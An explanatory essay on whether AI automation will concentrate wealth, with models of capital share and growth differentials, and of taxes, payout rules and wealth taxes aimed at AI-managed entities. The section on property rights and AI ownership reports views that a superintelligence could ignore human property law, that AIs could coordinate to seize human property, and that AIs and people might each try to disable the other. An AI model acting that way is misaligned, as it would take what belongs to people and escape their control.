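In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the share of income paid as wages will fall to zero. He argues that this can happen only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, making labour worthless, or if capital grows without limit while labour keeps some value.

Albrecht's main objection to unlimited growth is that fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If a computer chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new chips have to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. For capital to keep growing forever, new chips would have to keep earning 33% however many already existed. If the return fell below that, investors would stop adding to the total. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, but not all of it.

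Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can substitute for labour once capital has replaced labour completely. But Albrecht is asking whether the economy would ever reach that point, and getting there could take decades.

Ownership could become much more concentrated even if Albrecht is right. Suppose workers save a tenth of their pay, and total wealth equals five years of national income. If wages are 60% of income, workers' savings add 1.2% to total wealth each year. If wages fall to 20% of income, they add only 0.4%. An owner with a one-point growth differential would lose share in the first case, but in the second its share could slowly rise towards 60%, even though wages haven't fallen to zero.

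Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks people may keep paying for human contact. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI. Their offers for the human-made print fell a lot if there were 500 copies, while their offers for the AI print didn't change. Even if AI did most of a doctor's work, patients might pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis.

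Trammell answers with the example of a medieval Mongolian predicting how people will spend their money once machines make everything cheap. The Mongolian might expect people to have enough horses, yurts and yogurt, and to spend the rest on singers. In fact, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell expects something similar with AI but says either outcome is possible.

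Trammell also argues that people's tastes may matter less if they save at different rates. Someone who only wants a comfortable life will eventually spend more on human services, while someone who wants to explore the universe will keep investing in machines and in the long run will own most of the wealth. The economy's spending would then reflect the second person's tastes, even if few people shared them.

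In the same conversation, Imas said there was so far very little sign that AI had affected overall American employment. Workers still receive about 60% of income by the usual measures, so new savings are still diluting old fortunes.

### Will heirs keep spending the money?

Most large fortunes in the past were broken up by heirs' spending and gifts to charity. Imas pointed out that the great industrialists built libraries, usually as they got older. Patel replied that future owners might live much longer, or find ways to keep a trust accumulating after their deaths. Mowshowitz expects AI to end ageing in any world as advanced as the one Trammell and Patel describe, so there might be few inheritances to spend or tax.

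*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) includes this kind of loss in a model of automation. Each year, a fraction $p$ of households lose all their assets in a "dissipation shock", such as a failed business or an heir who spends everything. In the simplest version of the model, average wealth stays constant, while the wealth of households that avoid a shock grows at a rate of $p\alpha$ a year. Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

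Automation raises $\alpha$, so surviving fortunes grow faster before a shock hits them. Among people with the same skills, the richest fraction $q$ eventually holds a share of

$$q^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

Wealth here includes the value of future wages. If $\alpha$ is 20%, the richest 1% hold only 2.5% of all wealth, which is far too equal to be realistic. At 50% they hold 10%, and at 80% they hold 40%. Trammell and Patel expect $\alpha$ to approach 100%, in which case the share of the richest 1% would too.

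An owner that never suffered a shock would do especially well. If 4% of households lost their fortunes each year, a trust with no heirs that otherwise spent like everyone else would increase its share by about 0.8% a year when $\alpha$ is 20%, doubling it in 87 years. When $\alpha$ is 80%, its share would grow by about 3.2% a year and double in 22 years. An AI-managed entity could have this advantage without investing any better than others, but so could a well-run human trust.

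Moll and colleagues applied a more realistic version of their model, with risky investments, to American automation between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share of income before depreciation rose from 34.5% to about 43%. The model produced about 70% of the increase in inequality among top incomes. By the formula for the richest fraction, that is equivalent to the top 0.1%'s share of income rising from about 4% to 9%. But they acknowledge that the model takes much longer to reach its new distribution than the American economy did.

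### A simulated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulated 2,000 households whose investment returns differed persistently. Without taxes, the richest 1% ended up with about 12% of wealth when the standard deviation of returns was three percentage points, 24% when it was five, and 39% when it was seven.

The best investors didn't end up with all the wealth in this simulation because poorer households replaced 2% of households each period, and workers kept buying shares with their wages. Wossnig assumes that production still requires both machines and labour, so the simulation doesn't test what would happen if work disappeared.

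Ownership shifted further when a country rented its AI from abroad. The foreign owner charged a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output and used its savings to buy local capital. Over 600 periods, foreigners came to own about 70% of the country's capital. When the fee grew along with automation, they came to own almost all of it.

The licence fee is an inflow to the foreign owner, so this drift can happen without a better return on investments, but only if AI companies keep charging much more than their costs. Wossnig notes that leading AI companies were still losing money, and that competition could prevent them from ever charging that much.

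### Could one country outgrow all the others?

The discussion so far has assumed a constant growth differential. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a case where it widens as the leader grows. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output and better technology. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones.

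Suppose two countries that don't trade produce 60% and 40% of world output, and at first grow by 6% and 4% a year. If those rates held, the larger country would produce 67% of the total after 15 years. If each country's growth rate instead rose in proportion to its output, the larger one would produce 86%. Growth like that can't continue for long, because the equation gives the larger country infinite output less than two years later.

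Trade changes the result because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or group of allies needs more than half of world output to pull away. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output.

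Other countries could also copy the leader's technology, which Davidson considers the most serious objection. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories are. A German factory might then use American AI to build robots that stay in Germany. Davidson thinks the leader could pull away only if it made a determined national effort to stop this. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the view that rivals will eventually erode any early lead by investing and imitating, and that only the speed is uncertain. But a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and copying happen at human speed, so a head start of months might be enough.

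A country's share of output also differs from its citizens' share of ownership. Foreigners own about 41% of American stock, so they would receive much of the gain if American companies outgrew the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks a single company could do it too, though this is less likely. It would need a temporary monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally estimated that equipment would take about a year to double just after AI matched human abilities, but later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already improved itself a great deal by then.

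### Would property rights survive?

All of these calculations assume that courts keep enforcing property rights while a few owners take over most of the economy. Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but doesn't expect courts to keep enforcing those rights. Mowshowitz would expect voters to redistribute extreme fortunes if they stayed in control. If they lost control, whoever took over could decide who owned what. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks human property law would be useless against a superintelligence.

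Trammell and Patel think voters could keep their power after losing their jobs. They argue that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because the economy would no longer depend on rewarding hard work. They also suggest that ordinary people may keep some leverage because they could cause damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies that viruses threaten people far more than a state run by machines, and that such a state might respond by keeping fewer people around.

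### When AI owns the wealth

If AI managed every pension fund in the world, the pensioners would still be the beneficial owners. The result would be very different if AIs owned assets themselves, but at present AIs are property. The law professor Peter Salib argues in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that treating AIs as property makes a catastrophe more likely.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, compare the relationship between people and capable AIs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be safer if it disabled the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. People and AIs could then make many small trades, so each side would have something to lose from a conflict.

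Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that owned property would have a reason to leave people's property alone, even if they didn't need human workers, because seizing it would make their own property seem less safe. Assadi thinks this is mainly why the other American states don't amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. AI companies would also have to train AIs that wanted to repay their training costs, which would give the companies a commercial reason to make AIs share human goals.

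Assadi accepts that this protection could fail. A single AI far stronger than everyone else wouldn't need anyone's trust, and AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly might take human property while respecting one another's. Assadi thinks both are unlikely if many different AIs join the economy gradually, and puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI's ability to improve itself at 5 to 10%.

People could also lose most of their share without any theft. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Mowshowitz thinks they would. AIs could save their wages, and these new savings would dilute old fortunes, as human savings once did. If AIs began with nothing, earned the same returns as people and added savings worth 2% of all wealth each year, the human share would fall to half in 35 years and 37% in 50.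 The amount they could save would depend on how much of their pay went on computing and repaying the companies that trained them.

People might still become much richer. If human wealth grew by 8% a year over those 50 years, it would become about 47 times as large. Mowshowitz would be happy with that kind of outcome if it were safe, but thinks AIs might eventually take what people had left. Assadi answers that AIs would still want secure property for themselves, even when people no longer did any useful work and lived entirely on their investments.

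## Which taxes and rules would stop the drift?

A tax stops an owner from gaining share only if it slows that owner's growth more than the others'. A 2% annual wealth tax on everyone would raise a lot of money, but an owner whose wealth was growing two percentage points a year faster than the others' would still be growing two points faster after the tax.

### How each tax changes the lead

Suppose a group of large owners holds 10% of all wealth and earns 7% a year, while everyone else earns 5%. Nobody spends anything or adds savings.

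| Yearly tax | Large owners' growth | Everyone else's growth | Lead (points) | Years from 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 5% | 2 | 110 |
| 2% of everyone's wealth | 5% | 3% | 2 | 110 |
| 25% of everyone's investment income | 5.25% | 3.75% | 1.5 | 146 |
| 1% of the large owners' wealth | 6% | 5% | 1 | 220 |
| 2% of the large owners' wealth | 5% | 5% | 0 | never |

A flat wealth tax lowers both growth rates by the same amount, so the growth differential $d$ doesn't change. A tax at rate $t$ on investment income takes more from whoever earns more, which reduces the differential to $(1-t)d$. A wealth tax of $w$ points that only the large owners pay reduces it to $d-w$.

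In practice the income tax does less than this, because governments mostly tax gains when owners sell. Take two investors whose shares rise by 12% and 7% a year and pay no dividends. A yearly tax of 23.8% would cut the five-point gap in their annual returns to 3.8 points. If both instead sell after 30 years and pay the tax then, the gap is 4.85 points.

An income tax also does not reduce a lead that comes from spending less. If two owners earn 7% and only one of them spends 2% of its wealth a year, a 25% tax lowers both returns to 5.25%, but the gap between their growth rates stays at two points. If one owner is exempt, raising the tax from 25% to 50% doubles the advantage that owner gets from the exemption.

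How the revenue is used matters too. If the government distributes the proceeds of a 2% flat wealth tax equally and people save the money, the payments dilute large fortunes just as new savings of 2% a year from wages would. If people spend the money, the tax doesn't change anyone's share of wealth.

A smaller tax is enough where people are saving from their wages. With a five-point lead and new savings worth 2% of all wealth a year, a tax of 2.8 points would hold the large owners' share at 10%. If wages shrank and new savings fell to 0.4%, the tax would have to be about 4.6 points.

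### The case for letting productive owners pull ahead

*Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a flat wealth tax is better for the economy than an income tax because, unlike an income tax, it doesn't narrow the gap in after-tax returns. In the paper's example, two brothers, Fredo and Michael, each have $100 million. Fredo earns nothing, Michael earns 20%, and the government needs to raise $5 million.

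A 25% tax on investment income falls entirely on Michael, who ends the year with $115 million. A 2.5% wealth tax costs each brother $2.5 million, leaving Michael with $117.5 million and Fredo with $97.5 million. If this continued for ten years, Michael would own 80% of their combined wealth under the income tax and 87% under the wealth tax.

In the full model, the economy gains from this because productive entrepreneurs can't borrow as much as they could use, so they can expand faster if they own more. Replacing a 25% tax on capital income with a 1.19% wealth tax that raised the same revenue increased output by 9.2% and wages by 8%. The average gain for people entering the economy was equivalent to consuming about 7% more. But the richest 1%'s share of wealth rose from 36% to 43%.

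Output and concentration both rise because wealth moves to the people who earn the most on it. In the model, this shift is limited because entrepreneurs lose their advantage and their children often lack their ability. An AI-managed entity that kept its advantage and had no heirs would be closer to Michael in the simple example, who would eventually own everything if the brothers' returns never changed.

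Guvenen and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to proposals for an extra tax on billionaires, because they studied a broad tax that replaces another tax. Their tax would also apply to the book value of a company's assets, not to what investors would pay for the company. Suppose a company's assets have a book value of $100 million, but its market value is $300 million because investors expect high profits. A 2% tax costs it $2 million if applied to book value and $6 million if applied to market value. A tax on market value therefore takes more from productive owners, which weakens the efficiency gain but limits concentration more.

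### Skill or market power?

In *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality*, Frøseth (2026) proves a more general version of the same result for investors whose returns also vary by luck. If some investors persistently earn higher returns than others, a flat wealth tax leaves the gap between their returns unchanged, while taxes on company profits and shareholders' income shrink it. At the US rates of 21% and 23.8%, collected every year, a gap of five percentage points would fall to about three.

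Frøseth argues that skilled investors pull ahead faster under a flat wealth tax than under an income tax that raises the same amount, contrary to the common objection that a wealth tax punishes skill. The drawback is that unskilled investors with some other lasting advantage also pull ahead faster.

Frøseth gives the example of a restaurant owner in the Norwegian city of Tromsø who earns 15% a year. The accounts don't show whether this return comes from talent or from having very few competitors. If it comes from talent, the economy gains when the owner has more capital, but if it comes from a lack of competition, the tax system is helping a local monopoly grow. Frøseth thinks the problem is worst for digital platforms that customers can't easily leave, and suggests combining a wealth tax with stronger competition policy or a tax on excess profits.

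The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much of the difference in returns comes from skill. Society would lose much less by taxing away an AI-managed fund's lead if that lead came from beating other traders than if it came from building better factories.

### What happened when Denmark cut its wealth tax

Denmark used to charge 2.2% a year on household wealth above a threshold that only about the richest 2% exceeded. It began cutting the tax in 1989, lowered the rate to 1% by 1991, and abolished the tax in 1997. In *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) used the government's wealth records to study what happened after the cuts began.

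The reform also doubled the threshold for married couples. Some couples stopped paying the tax, while single people with the same wealth still paid 1%. After eight years, the tax cut had raised those couples' taxable wealth by about 19% relative to the single people's.

To study the very rich, Jakobsen and colleagues used a rule that capped a household's personal taxes at 78% of its income. Capped households owed no extra tax when their wealth grew, either before or after the reform, so the lower rate didn't change their incentive to save. Over eight years, the taxable wealth of other households in the top 1% rose about 31% relative to that of capped households.

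That gain is between three and four percentage points a year, although the tax rate fell by only 1.2 points. The tax these households saved, and the returns on it, explain about a fifth of the gain. The rest came from changes in behaviour, such as spending less or hiding less wealth from the tax authorities. A wealth tax could therefore reduce rich families' lead by more than its rate. An AI-managed entity that already reinvested everything would have no spending to adjust, so the effect on it would probably be closer to the rate.

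The response built up gradually and should eventually slow. Jakobsen and colleagues fitted a model to the eight-year results and used it to simulate 30 years. The simulated gains were 30% for the couples and 65% for the very rich, or about 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points a year.

The result for the very rich is less certain than the one for couples. Households at the cap were much richer than the others and their wealth was already growing faster before the reform, so the estimate assumes that this difference in growth would have continued. Neither comparison can separate real saving from tax avoidance, because owners reported the value of some assets themselves, including unlisted shares. The study also covers only people who were already rich, so it can't show whether the tax discouraged others from starting businesses.

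National figures don't show an obvious effect either. The richest Danes' share of wealth stabilised after the late 1990s, while the richest Americans' share kept rising. Pension savings grew quickly in Denmark and were spread fairly evenly, which may have hidden the effect of the tax cuts.

### The 5% payout rule

American private foundations must pay out about 5% of the value of their investments each year. They have until the end of the following year to do so and owe a 30% tax on any shortfall. Grants to charities, low-interest loans to charitable projects, and the reasonable costs of running the foundation's charitable work all count toward the payout.

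A foundation can also meet the rule by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so the money can count towards the foundation's 5% and still stay invested.

The rule holds foundations back much less when returns are high. Suppose other owners spend a fifth of their investment returns.

| Return | Other owners' growth | Foundation's growth after paying out 5% | Foundation's lead (points) |
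|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5.6% | 2% | −3.6 |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 24% | 25% | +1 |

Congress could raise the percentage or base the payout on the return. If foundations had to pay out 70% of what they earned, they would pay 4.9% of their assets in the first row and 21% in the last, and would lose share in both.

### Proposals for an automated economy

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a yearly tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would slow growth, and by more than such a tax would today. Long-run growth now depends mostly on better technology, but if machines could build more machines without human workers, it would depend directly on how much people reinvested. If capital returned 30% a year and people reinvested 80% of that return, the economy would grow by 24% a year. If a tax lowered the reinvested share to 70%, growth would fall to 21%,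 and after 20 years the economy would be about 40% smaller than it would have been without the tax.

They think the tax would still be worth having for anyone who wants to limit inequality. A progressive tax on spending would have similar effects on growth, but rich people could delay their spending until a government lowered the rate, and they would control the capital in the meantime.

Taxing large inheritances might do less to discourage saving, because most people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. The government could use the revenue to top up small inheritances or give every newborn some capital.

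Trammell and Patel also suggest extending the foundations' payout rule to individuals, who would then have to spend a minimum amount. If the state confiscated any shortfall, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some limit. A spending minimum is simple, and politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax. But rich people might meet it by "spending" on things that are close to investments, such as research.

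Letting more people invest in private companies would instead raise small savers' returns. Banks could invest ordinary savings in these companies, though the government would probably have to insure more of the risk. The government could also make it easier to list shares, or put higher taxes on companies that stay private. Giving small savers the same investments at the same price would remove any advantage large investors get from private companies, but not an advantage that comes from saving more.

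### When capital can leave

Capital moves between countries more easily than people do. Factories mostly stay where they are, but their owners can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and the first raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and invests all of those earnings in the second country, it will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. With a 100% return, this takes about seven months.

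Faster depreciation makes leaving even easier, because owners can leave by not replacing what wears out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. Automated factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and might even operate in international waters or in space.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax on capital would need international agreement. Governments can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But a haven with many robots might develop an economy too large to threaten. AI could help countries enforce an agreement by monitoring one another,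 but Trammell and Patel call this a "tenuous hope".

Land can't be moved, which makes it easier to tax. But income from natural resources is only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that without making them worthless to own.

### Recent votes on taxing the largest fortunes

Voters and parliaments have rejected most of the recent attempts to tax wealth. In November 2026 Californians voted 52.8% to 47.2% against Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. The union behind it plans to try again in 2028 (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. Voters also narrowly banned future state taxes on financial assets, and only another ballot measure can undo the ban (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal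 faced a major setback despite big wins*, 2026).

A one-time tax would do little to stop the drift. An owner that loses 5% of its wealth to the tax, but whose wealth still grows two percentage points a year faster than others', regains its relative position in about two and a half years.

The economist Gabriel Zucman, who also worked on the Danish study, proposed that people in France with more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. A family whose other taxes came to 0.4% of its wealth would owe another 1.6%. The National Assembly rejected versions of this in October 2026, according to Boursorama's *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"* (2026). The Senate did the same in November, according to *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman* (Jacquot, 2026). *La Hongrie vote sa taxe Zucman, qu'attend la France ?*, by Attac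 France, a campaign group that supports the tax, reports that Hungary's parliament has passed a tax on large fortunes.

In *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, Timbeau (2026) objects that Zucman's tax would reward owners for keeping their companies off the stock market. A private company's value is uncertain until it sells shares to new investors, so its founder could keep the tax low by avoiding such sales. Timbeau would tax all gains when the owner sells an asset, gives it away or leaves it to heirs. This makes valuation easier, but an owner that never dies could avoid the tax indefinitely by keeping its assets.

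### Which measures reach an AI-managed entity?

The government can easily tax an AI-managed fund that belongs to ordinary investors by taxing the investors, but a company with no human owners would escape any tax that applies only to people.

| Measure | AI-managed fund with human owners | AI-managed company with no owners |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on company profits | Reaches the companies it invests in | Reaches it, but not gains on shares it hasn't sold |
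| Wealth tax on people | Reaches the owners, if officials can find them | Misses it |
| Inheritance tax | Reaches the owners when they die | Misses it |
| Wealth tax on companies and trusts | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Minimum payout | Reaches it | Reaches it, if the law says who gets the money |
| Wider access to private companies | Reduces any lead from private investments | Reduces any lead from private investments |

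California's and France's proposals both targeted people. Guvenen and colleagues leave open whether households or companies should pay a wealth tax, but if a company has no owners, only a tax on the company itself would work.

A fairly low tax or payout requirement could stop the drift. In the earlier comparison of owners who hold American shares, the ownerless company grew 2.2 percentage points a year faster than a family that avoided estate tax. A yearly tax of 2.2% on the assets of ownerless companies would remove that lead, and so would a rule that they pay out 2.2% of their assets each year to people or charities. The recipients would have to be independent, since otherwise the company could pay another company run by the same AI.

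A government could also replace the inheritance tax with a charge at fixed dates. Britain already does this with many family trusts, which pay up to 6% of their value every ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. A 40% charge every 30 years would take 1.7 points a year from an ownerless company, as much as the full American estate tax takes from a family.

Higher rates for larger entities would be harder to enforce. If a tax started at $1 billion, a company with $50 billion could split itself into 51 smaller ones and owe nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to count companies under common control as one owner, but officials often don't know who controls a company, even when a person controls it. Sharing an AI model wouldn't prove common control, because thousands of unrelated businesses rent the same models. Splitting wouldn't reduce a charge on ownerless companies at a flat rate,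 since the 51 small companies would together owe as much as the large one.
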